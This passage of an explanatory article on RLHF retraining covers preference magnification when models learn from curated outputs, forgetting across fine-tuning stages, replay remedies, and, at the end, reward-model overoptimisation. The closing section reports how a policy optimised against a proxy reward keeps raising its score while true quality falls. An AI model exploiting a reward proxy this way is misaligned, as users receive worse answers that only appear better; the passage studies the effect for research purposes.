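| 2 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% |
| 4 | 69% | 43% |
| 5 | 74% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 3% |

The share of responses in style A, $p$, grows by $0.2p(1-p)$ each round, so it keeps rising towards 100%. After ten rounds, 40 annotators still prefer B, but four pairs in five contain no B response for them to choose. To find out whether annotators' tastes have changed, the company should count votes only in pairs that contain both styles.

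Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) developed the general model behind this example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for instance, shows four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these picks, and other developers can train on it.

Ferbach and colleagues modeled a user who sees $K$ candidates and picks one, each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward. They proved that if every new model learns only from the picks, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. This average rises faster when the outputs differ more in reward. A small $K$ slows the process, because one round can multiply an output's share by at most $K$.

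As $K$ grows, the factor by which each round multiplies A's odds approaches 1.5, the same factor as with a moving reference model at β = 1. Retraining on picks from very large sets of candidates therefore amounts to RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier rated likely to show an aeroplane. The model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second test, the simulated user favoured images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever their class. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a company that selected answers for clarity might unintentionally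 favour brief ones.

### Why a lasting minority taste can survive

In this model, all users share one reward, and someone who picks the less popular style does so by chance. The 40 annotators who prefer detail may be different. Suppose they always pick a detailed answer if the set contains one, and the other 60 always pick a brief one if they can. With two candidates, the result is the same as before. With more candidates, the minority has more chances to find what it likes, and A's share settles lower:

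| Candidates per choice | A's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 60% |

When detailed answers are rare, each round of retraining multiplies their share by about $mK$, where $m$ is the share of annotators who prefer them and $K$ is the number of candidates per choice. Detailed answers persist only if $mK$ is greater than 1. This requires at least three candidates per choice if 40% of annotators prefer them, and more than twenty if 5% do.

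Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved a general version of this for large $K$. In their model, each choice follows one of two groups' reward functions, the first group's with probability $q$. If the two groups like sufficiently different outputs, the first group's favourites settle at a share close to $q$. If $q$ is 0.6, for example, and each group scores its favourite style three points above the other, the share ends up between about 58% and 63%. The guarantee weakens as the gap between the scores narrows.

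This protection disappears if the company trains one reward model on everybody's votes and uses it to pick the answers, as Meta did. Suppose brief and detailed answers are equally likely at first, and the reward model always scores brief ones slightly higher. With ten candidates per prompt, it would pick a detailed answer only when all ten are detailed, which happens about once in a thousand prompts. A company could instead train a reward model for each group and alternate between them. Choosing the probability $q$ would then be a policy decision about how much influence each group should have.

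### Reference data as a stabiliser

Another way to stop the growth is to add some of the original data to every round. If 20% of the training answers come from an original dataset that is half brief and half detailed, A's share becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}=0.2\times 0.5+0.8\,(1.2p-0.2p^2)$$

It rises to about 67.5% and stops, because at that point the original data pull it down exactly as much as the annotators' choices push it up. The end point depends on how much original data the company adds and what it contains:

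| Original data in each round | A's final share if the original data are 50–50 | If they are 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 89% | 91% |
| 10% | 79% | 84% |
| 20% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |

In the last column, the original data already favour A, so its share stays above 60%.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the theory to annotators who are noisy and differ from one another. Their update rule is

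$$p_{t+1}(y)=w\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)+(1-w)\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

$$H_t(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{\,r(y)+\varepsilon}}{e^{\,r(y)+\varepsilon}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}e^{\,r(y_k)+\varepsilon_k}}\right]$$

Here $p_t(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ after $t$ rounds, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of answers in the reference data, and $w$ is the share of reference data in each round. Selection multiplies the share of $y$ by $H_t(y)$. This factor is an average over the $K-1$ competing answers $y_k$, which the current model writes, and over the random terms $\varepsilon$, which represent differences between annotators and between occasions. In the two-answer example, the factor for A is $1.2-0.2p$.

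The results fall into four regimes:

| Reference data | Candidates per choice | Where retraining leads | Effect of a small change in the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Only the highest-scoring answers remain | Can change the end point completely |
| None | Infinite | Only the highest-scoring answers remain | Can change the end point completely |
| Some | Finite | One stable mixture, if $w>1-1/K$ | Small, under the same condition |
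| Some | Infinite | One stable mixture with a known formula, under milder conditions | Small, under a further condition on $w$ |

Without reference data, a few careless annotators could decide which of two answers every user eventually gets, because a 51–49 vote leads to A and a 49–51 vote leads to B. With 75% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves at most 2.5 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other, however many rounds the company runs.

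The condition on $w$ comes from comparing two versions of the model. If their output distributions differ by an amount $d$, the distributions of sets of $K$ candidates drawn from them differ by at most $Kd$, and so do those of the answers that annotators pick. Mixing in reference data reduces this bound to $(1-w)Kd$. If $(1-w)K$ is below 1, the two versions move closer every round, and every starting point leads to the same mixture. This requires more than 50% reference data for two candidates, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Ferbach and colleagues had already shown that under the same condition the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data, but not that it converges.

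The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example above has two candidates and settles with only 20% reference data, and any share above zero would be enough. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the threshold in general, but their results suggest that the threshold comes from the method of proof. The threshold approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, yet with infinitely many candidates any positive share is enough, provided the rewards are bounded and the original model sometimes produces the best-scoring answers.

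A stable mixture can still be lopsided, as in the example with 5% original data, where A's share stops at 89%. The diverse annotators in this theory also don't closely resemble the 40 who like detail, because the random terms are independent for each candidate, whereas someone who consistently prefers detail would favour every detailed answer in the set.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real reference data did not protect a model when malicious users selected some of its training data.

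Neither adding reference data nor adding a KL penalty guarantees good results. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts at cleaning up files. Each round started from the same base model and used up to three recent batches of successes plus 500 fixed reference examples. With ordinary SFT, training stopped between the sixth and eighth rounds because the model no longer succeeded often enough to supply new data. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. Combining the penalty with a loss that gave less weight to tokens the model assigned low probability kept all three runs going for ten rounds, with a final success rate of 92.3%.

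Ng and Dodgson selected attempts by whether they worked, not by anyone's preference, and studied only one task. Still, the failures show that problems can build up through the data even when every round starts from the same model.

### When people's tastes follow the model

So far, the annotators' preferences have been fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move a little towards the model's average output after each round.

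Suppose the share of annotators who prefer A moves a tenth of the way towards the model's rate of giving A each round. The model starts by giving A half the time, annotators choose between pairs of candidates, and no reference data is used. After ten rounds, the model gives A 95% of the time, compared with 89% when preferences are fixed, and 73% of the annotators prefer A. If the company polled them then, it might conclude that the model had followed their taste, when the model had also helped to shape it.

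The model's starting point can even reverse the majority preference. If the model initially gives A only 20% of the time, the annotators gradually get used to detailed answers. After four rounds, fewer than half of them prefer A, and the model then drifts towards B. If the annotators' preferences had stayed fixed, the model would have shifted towards A from the same starting point.

Wei and colleagues call this kind of outcome "winner lock-in" and attribute it to a sufficient initial advantage, but their theorem requires a very large one. For outputs with unrelated features, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' preferences must already be close to it. The theorem therefore shows that a dominant output stays dominant, but it doesn't show that a slight early lead is enough.

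In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 CIFAR-10-style images per round, and simulated users selected 5,000 of them. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes and the model trained only on their selections, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real images made up 90% of the training data in each round, the ten classes stayed close to equal under either initial preference. With 50% real images, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output. Using 20% real images only slightly reduced the concentration.

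These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes, because the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. In a run where they moved 30% of the way, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the model's output was still varied in the early rounds and made the users' preferences more varied too. The experiments mainly confirm what Ferbach and colleagues had found for fixed preferences. There is some evidence that real people's views shift this way. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant changed its users' opinions, though annotators who follow written instructions may be harder to influence.

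The more practical result is that the choice of reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, even though users preferred aeroplanes. With 50% real images spread evenly over the classes, all four fell short, at 6% to 8%. With only 33% real images, drawn mostly from those four classes, they reached 8% to 11%. The second mix cost about 7% more in total, because they had assumed that images of these classes were expensive to collect.

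The same idea works for the sleep answers when preferences are fixed. To hold A's share at 60%, the company would need reference data to make up about 32% of each round's data if half the reference answers were detailed, but only about 7% if all of them were.

### When models learn from each other

A company's training data may also include answers from other companies' models, selected by people with different tastes. Suppose one company's users prefer brief answers 60–40, another's prefer detailed ones by the same margin, and each company takes half of its selected answers from the other. If both models start out giving brief answers 50% of the time, the two preferences cancel out and both models stay at 50%.

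Other combinations can do more harm. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved that two such models stabilise if both use enough real data, but that more human selection can then leave a model further from what its own users want. They trained two CIFAR-10 image generators, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool ones. Each round used half real and half selected images. They then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images per round, which raised the selected share to 60%.

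The extra images improved the warm model's score when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. They lowered the score in the setting where the warm model relied most on the cool model and the cool model relied little on the warm one. This is not very surprising, since more of the added images then reflected the other group's taste.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang also argue that the interaction can reverse the effect of selection even when the selected data push in the right direction. Their worked example, a text model and an image model that learn from each other, is less convincing because, under their own update rule, the two models would swing further from the balance point every round and never reach it.

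The effect was milder in a test on two small language models, each with half a billion parameters. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but they improved on the kind of text the other model normally handled.

### From small models to deployed assistants

The image experiments show that selection and retraining can produce near-unanimity in real neural networks. However, they are a poor guide to how fast this would happen in an assistant, because the simulated users were far more one-sided than a 60–40 vote. In the main experiment by Wei and colleagues, an aeroplane had nearly 150 times the weight of another image in each choice, whereas the vote on sleep gives A only 1.5 times the weight of B.

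Real retraining was also slower than the theory predicts. With a weight of 150, ideal retraining would take aeroplanes from 10% to about 94% in one round, but the generator took many more rounds. One reason may be that each round kept half of the candidates and fine-tuned the model only briefly. A second type of generator reached only 58% to 59% aeroplanes after ten rounds, and its images became blurry. Real training would therefore probably take more rounds than the tables above show at the same strength of selection.

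An assistant also responds to prompts, whereas most of these generators produced images without one. Zhao and colleagues point out that their theory applies to each prompt separately, so a company's assistant could stop giving detailed answers about sleep but still give them about tax. There is little direct evidence on text. Wei and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but they tested it on four categories of news, not on different ways of helping a user.

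Real post-training differs from these experiments in ways that could slow magnification or speed it up. Meta's process for Llama 3 had only six rounds and took candidates from several models, but its DPO setting of β = 0.1 is much stronger than those in most of the examples above. The answers in Meta's Llama 2 comparisons grew longer over time, which may be a sign of magnification, although Meta was also asking for harder prompts.

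To test for magnification, a company could sample many answers to a fixed set of prompts after each round of training, record the share in each style, and ask the same annotators to vote on pairs with one answer in each style. If A's share keeps rising while the vote stays at 60–40, the training is causing the rise rather than a change in the annotators' preferences.

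## Forgetting when later training data pull in another direction

A majority preference grows stronger when every round of training repeats it. But later rounds often use revised labelling instructions or add a new kind of task. Training on the new data can then undo behaviour the model learned from the old data, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting has two causes, which need different remedies.

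One cause of forgetting is that new labels directly contradict old ones. Suppose annotators preferred brief answers about sleep 70% of the time under the old instructions and 20% of the time under the new ones. No model can match both figures, so training on the new labels makes the model lose the old behaviour.

The other cause is that topics share parameters. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering briefly are the sum of a general number, used for every question, and a separate number for each topic. After the old training, the model answers 70% of sleep questions and 70% of tax questions briefly, so both sums are 0.85. The company then trains on the new sleep labels until the model answers only 20% of sleep questions briefly. The sum for sleep has to fall by 2.23, to −1.39. The general number and the sleep number affect that sum equally, so gradient descent lowers each by 1.12. The sum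 for tax therefore falls by 1.12, to −0.27, and the model now answers only 43% of tax questions briefly, although no tax labels changed.

The company can fix the side effect by putting the old tax examples back into training, because some setting of the three numbers gives 70% on tax and 20% on sleep. More data can't resolve the contradiction between the sleep labels, so the company has to choose which ones it wants.

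### Side effects in real models

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small conversational models on 9,600 questions and answers about either engineering or biomedicine. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general requests had averaged about 340. After training, the typical answer to a set of unrelated instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for an all-lowercase letter to a friend about going to vote, wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

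Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required written answers, but by only 0.4 points on a general knowledge test that Shi and colleagues scored by the probability the model gave to each option. The models had mostly kept their knowledge but had learned to be terse everywhere. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a theoretical parallel in a simple classifier, where examples with correct labels can still disturb earlier predictions because training also fits the style of the new task.

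Fine-tuning can remove a behaviour long before it removes the ability behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on texts that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own writing, but they could still interpret those rules in a text for orders of magnitude more training steps.

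The time until the behaviour stopped was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, while the time until the ability faded was inversely proportional to the square of that rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time needed to suppress a behaviour but quadruple the time until the model lost the ability. If the same holds for assistants, a model that has stopped giving detailed answers about sleep could probably still write them, and a little retraining might bring them back.

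### Training on one objective after another

Companies often collect preference data for one quality at a time and train on the sets in sequence. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how later training affects preferences learned earlier. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of objectives, in both orders. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter, here about 1% of the total. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, which also served as its reference.

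They scored every model on preference pairs kept out of training. The margin is β, here 0.3, times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the original model. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which those odds have risen at all, so the original model counts as 50%. The table shows what happened to the objective that came first:

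| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First objective's margin, before and after the second stage | Change | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | −69% | 66% → 55% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | −24% | 67% → 61% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | −7% | 86% → 80% |
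| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | −22% | 66% → 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | +98% | 67% → 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | +20% | 96% → 96% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | +84% | 85% → 88% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | +146% | 82% → 84% |

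The largest loss was on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Helpfulness training had multiplied the original model's odds of the more helpful answer by about 11 on a typical pair, and harmlessness training then reduced that factor to about 2.

The loss was 69% in one training order and 24% in the other, but the finished models were quite similar. The model trained on harmlessness last did slightly worse on both measures, scoring 0.228 on helpfulness and 0.609 on harmlessness, compared with 0.283 and 0.707 for the other order. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed, so this small difference may be due to chance.

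Some pairs of objectives helped each other. After training only on following instructions, the UltraFeedback model already scored 84% on honesty, so the second stage mostly continued the first. When harmlessness came second on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points, so one measure isn't enough. A minority of preference pairs with large gains must have pulled the average up while many others got worse.

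Within a single run, some pairs also improved while others got worse. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average fell. The losses were largest on pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the preferred answer, whereas on UltraFeedback pairs of this kind gained the most.

### What the gradients rule out

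Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective was directly reversing the first. A gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises a loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. For a training step of size $\eta$ on new data, the loss on old data changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|\,\|g_{\text{new}}\|\cos\theta+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}H\,g_{\text{new}}$$

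The gradients on the old and new data are $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$, the bars denote their lengths, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. $H$ is the curvature of the old loss. If $\cos\theta$ is −1, every step on the new data undoes the old training. If $\cos\theta$ is 0, the first term disappears, but the curvature term can still raise the old loss as steps accumulate.

The average cosines between the gradients ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles. This is evidence against strong, direct opposition between the objectives, but it does not rule out side effects. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that gradual drift or the absence of the old data is a more likely explanation for the forgetting.

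They treat the evidence as suggestive because they measured gradients only on the adapter and compared them with one fixed batch of old examples. Small batches also make gradients noisy, which pushes the measured cosine towards zero even when the underlying directions differ.

A second check compared the direction of the adapter's later movement with the adapter itself and again found them at right angles. This adds little evidence, because the adapter after the first stage still consisted mostly of its random starting values, and almost any update would be nearly perpendicular to those. With LoRA's usual settings, the starting values alone have a length of about 48.9, and the adapters after the first stage had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4.

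None of this tests what happens when annotators contradict each other. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets in HH-RLHF contain different kinds of prompts and overlap by only 0.86%, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pair whose label was reversed between the sets. The other datasets also paired different qualities, such as verbosity and coherence, rather than opposite judgements of the same quality.

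A reversed label would give a very different result. If the old data prefer A to B and the new data prefer B to A for the same prompt, the two DPO losses depend on the same difference in log-probabilities with opposite signs, so their gradients on that pair point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1). To study changing instructions, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same pairs labelled under both versions of the instructions.

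### A skill that dropped out of the data

Meta encountered forgetting in 2023 while training successive versions of Llama 2. It fine-tuned each version on answers picked by a reward model. Through the third version, these answers came only from the version immediately before. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry.

Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported considerable improvement and said this dealt with the problem, but it published no figures. It had noticed the loss by reading outputs rather than through a formal test.

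Meta also says that each new version started from the base model. If so, training the third version did not overwrite a skill stored in the second version's parameters. More probably, the second version wrote few good rhymes or the reward model seldom selected them, so the third version had few to learn from. Restarting from the base model does not restore examples that have disappeared from the data.

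### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, general knowledge questions or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, mathematics and safety. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers written by a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

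| Model | Training task | SFT: trained task | SFT: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: trained task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
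| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT was better than reinforcement learning at teaching the model to follow precise instructions, but it damaged other abilities far more. The original Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark. It won none after SFT on arithmetic, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task. In the one comparison that Chen and colleagues show, a lower learning rate reduced the damage from SFT, but the model then learned less, even with more epochs.

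Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current model. SFT raises the probability of text from another source, which the model might rarely have written, and this can require large changes to its parameters. Reinforcement learning only changes the relative probabilities of answers the model already gives.

The training objectives seem at first to imply that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, so it heavily penalises the model for missing any kind of answer that the ideal policy gives. Reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which allows the model to concentrate on one kind of answer and drop the rest.

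Chen and colleagues explored this by modelling old and new behaviour as bell curves. When the policy was a single curve, which had to move away from the old behaviour to reach the new one, SFT did forget less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour against 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the nearer one to the new behaviour and left the other almost untouched, while SFT took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the two-curve case is probably more realistic. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

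Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions, so the penalty wasn't the main reason for the advantage. SFT on the original model's own correct answers was not enough to prevent forgetting, because those answers became outdated as the model changed. Generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting and takes less compute than generating them at every step.

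*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in one 3-billion-parameter model. The model learned a science task faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities.

These rewards came from automatic checks, not annotators' preferences. A policy could also keep other skills, such as arithmetic, but lose a minority style if reinforcement learning removed nearly all of its detailed answers about sleep.

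A model trained with reinforcement learning can also forget what it learned from its own training data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt provides no training signal when the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. Prompts that the model has mastered therefore stop contributing to training, and the model can forget how to solve them while it learns others.

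To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and used the same answers for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured how far each problem's success rate had fallen from its earlier peak. For a Llama model on programming, the average fall was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with shuffling. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task.

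### Several rounds of fine-tuning in a row

In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) audited a project that had repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach computer science in Chinese. After a first round of SFT, the project added six more versions, each continuing from earlier fine-tuning. The later answers looked better. They overlapped more with reference answers, and an AI judge preferred a later version to the first in 87 of the 126 comparisons it decided consistently.

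Zhang and Fan then gave every version 1,359 multiple-choice questions on the subject. The original model answered 70.86% correctly. The six later versions, which had learned to write like a textbook, scored between 67.11% and 68.43%, or 2.4 to 3.75 points lower. One version's score on computer networks questions fell by 12.3 points.

The results are weaker evidence that the damage builds up from round to round. The first fine-tuned version had already fallen to 68.65%, so most of the loss in most later versions came from the first round.

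A model trained afresh from the original recovered to 70.79%. The project had also doubled the size of the adapter, increased the number of examples per update from one to eight, and added data that a language model had checked for accuracy, so the recovery could have come from any of these changes. The AI judge gave the recovered model and the one in use 61 wins each, so the team kept the one in use, even though it was less accurate. The comparison used only 144 prompts, so it could reliably detect a lead only if one model won at least 63% of the decided cases.

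### Replaying old examples

The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Meta's fix for Llama 2 was a form of replay. Shi and colleagues had each model answer 9,600 general requests before fine-tuning and saved the answers. They then trained it on the new facts while penalising departures from its original word probabilities on those answers. This reduced the average decline on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as they had without it.

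Where the penalty applied mattered a great deal:

| Text on which the penalty kept the model close to the original | Average decline on general tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 points |
| The new factual answers | 20.6 points |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | 9.2 points |
| The original model's answers to general requests | 2.4 points |

A KL penalty on the new prompts therefore gives limited protection against forgetting on other prompts. In the sleep example, keeping the model close to its reference on sleep questions would do little to preserve its answers about tax.

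Forgetting also depends on whose answers the company replays. When Shi and colleagues trained directly on saved answers instead of matching probabilities, the average decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with other answers to the same requests. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports replaying the model's own outputs. In its hardest test, later tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 13.93 points without replay, 2.29 points with a 1% replay budget, and 0.65 points with a 10% budget.

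Replay requires the company to store old data, or at least old prompts, and to use computing power on examples that teach the model nothing new. Shi and colleagues used one replayed answer for every new one, doubling the number of texts in each training step.

### Staying close to earlier policies

*COPR* (2024) combines a small amount of replay with targets taken from earlier policies. At each stage it works like this:

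1. The method turns annotators' ranking of the answers to a prompt into evenly spaced rewards. With two answers, the preferred one gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5.
2. It uses these rewards and the previous policy to calculate the ideal probability of each ranked answer, with the same exponential formula as in RLHF.
3. It trains the policy to match those probabilities and stores the targets for a small share of the prompts.
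4. In later stages, it penalises the policy for moving further from the stored targets. The weight of the penalty rises automatically when performance on old prompts gets worse.

Ordinary DPO widens the gap between two answers each time it replays a pair, whereas a stored target stays fixed. With β = 1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the target for the preferred answer about sleep would be 73%, however many times the pair was replayed. But the target would be 73% whether 60 annotators or all 100 preferred that answer, because the method uses only which answer ranked higher.

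The test consisted of three tasks in sequence: answering questions, summarising posts and continuing film reviews positively. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-7B ended with these results:

| Method | Average score | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on each task in turn | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR with 5% replay | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.786 | – |

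COPR had a higher average score than DPO with replay because it learned the tasks better in the first place; it didn't forget less. Removing the penalty lowered COPR's average to 0.700. COPR requires more storage and a more complicated training procedure than simple replay, for a modest improvement.

A company can also prepare the earlier policy for later training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) maximise the lowest average reward among all policies within a set KL distance of the current one. The resulting objective, $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\lambda}]$, favours consistent rewards. With $\lambda=1$, a policy whose answers all earn a reward of 1 scores 1.00, while a policy whose answers earn 0 or 2 equally often scores 0.57, although both average 1. In their tests, models trained this way kept more of their safety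 behaviour through later fine-tuning, without extra computation. However, the method cannot restore a skill that a model has already lost.

### Restarting and joint retraining

Restarting from the base model, as Meta apparently did for Llama 3, removes any side effects that earlier fine-tuning left in the parameters. But the developer has to pay for all of post-training again, and a model restarted on the new data alone would lose everything it had learned from the old data. Restarting therefore makes most sense when combined with joint retraining, which mixes all the old and new data.

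Joint retraining was the strongest method in the COPR experiments, and it avoids order effects between objectives because the model is trained on them all at once. It is also the most expensive method, since the company has to keep every dataset and the cost grows with each round. It also cannot resolve contradictions between old and new labels, because pooling them only produces a compromise.

### How replay brings back withdrawn labels

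Replay has the same problem on a smaller scale. It preserves whatever preferences are in the old data, including those the company has deliberately abandoned. If old sleep comparisons make up 10% of the training data, the detailed answer's lead in score shrinks only from 1.39 to 1.10. With the equal mix of old and new data that Shi and colleagues used, it shrinks to 0.20. COPR's stored targets would have a similar effect, because the penalty would apply to the intended change as well as to forgetting and pull the policy back.

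The company should therefore replay only the old comparisons that the revision doesn't affect, such as those about tax. It should select the model's own old answers with the same care, even though these have no preference labels. If the earlier model learned to be brief under the withdrawn instructions, replaying its saved answers about sleep will train the model to be brief again.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) automated this kind of sorting for classifiers whose labels follow explicit rules. If a bank lowers the threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between the two amounts need new labels. Across a set of such revisions, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records and took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling and retraining on everything. Labelling instructions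 for conversational models are rarely so exact, so a person or an AI judge usually has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion such as "covers what the user needs to know".

Old labels left out of training can still be kept for later use. In simulated robot control, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that using only recent data worked better after large permanent changes, but older data became useful again when earlier conditions returned. A company that later decides its model's answers have become too long could likewise reuse its old comparisons.

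## Overfitting to the reward model over successive rounds

Replay can preserve old behaviour, but it does not correct errors in the reward model used in each new round. A reward model is only reliable for answers like those the annotators compared. When training moves the policy towards other kinds of answer, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

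Suppose annotators compare answers of 60 to 300 words to health questions and mostly prefer the shorter ones. The reward model learns simply to subtract about 0.0017 points for every word. This correctly puts the 60-word answer A 0.405 points above the 300-word answer B, but it also puts "Go to bed earlier tonight" 0.09 points above A, although no annotator would choose it. With β = 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds of that five-word answer against A by 2.5. Ten rounds would multiply them by about 11,000 if each round took the previous policy as its reference and nobody corrected the reward model.

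Overoptimisation can lead to an answer that none of the 100 annotators like, whereas a growing majority preference at least leads to one that 60 of them like.

### How score and quality come apart

Measuring overfitting to a reward model with human annotators would take a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each small model using PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the highest-scoring one.

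True quality rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

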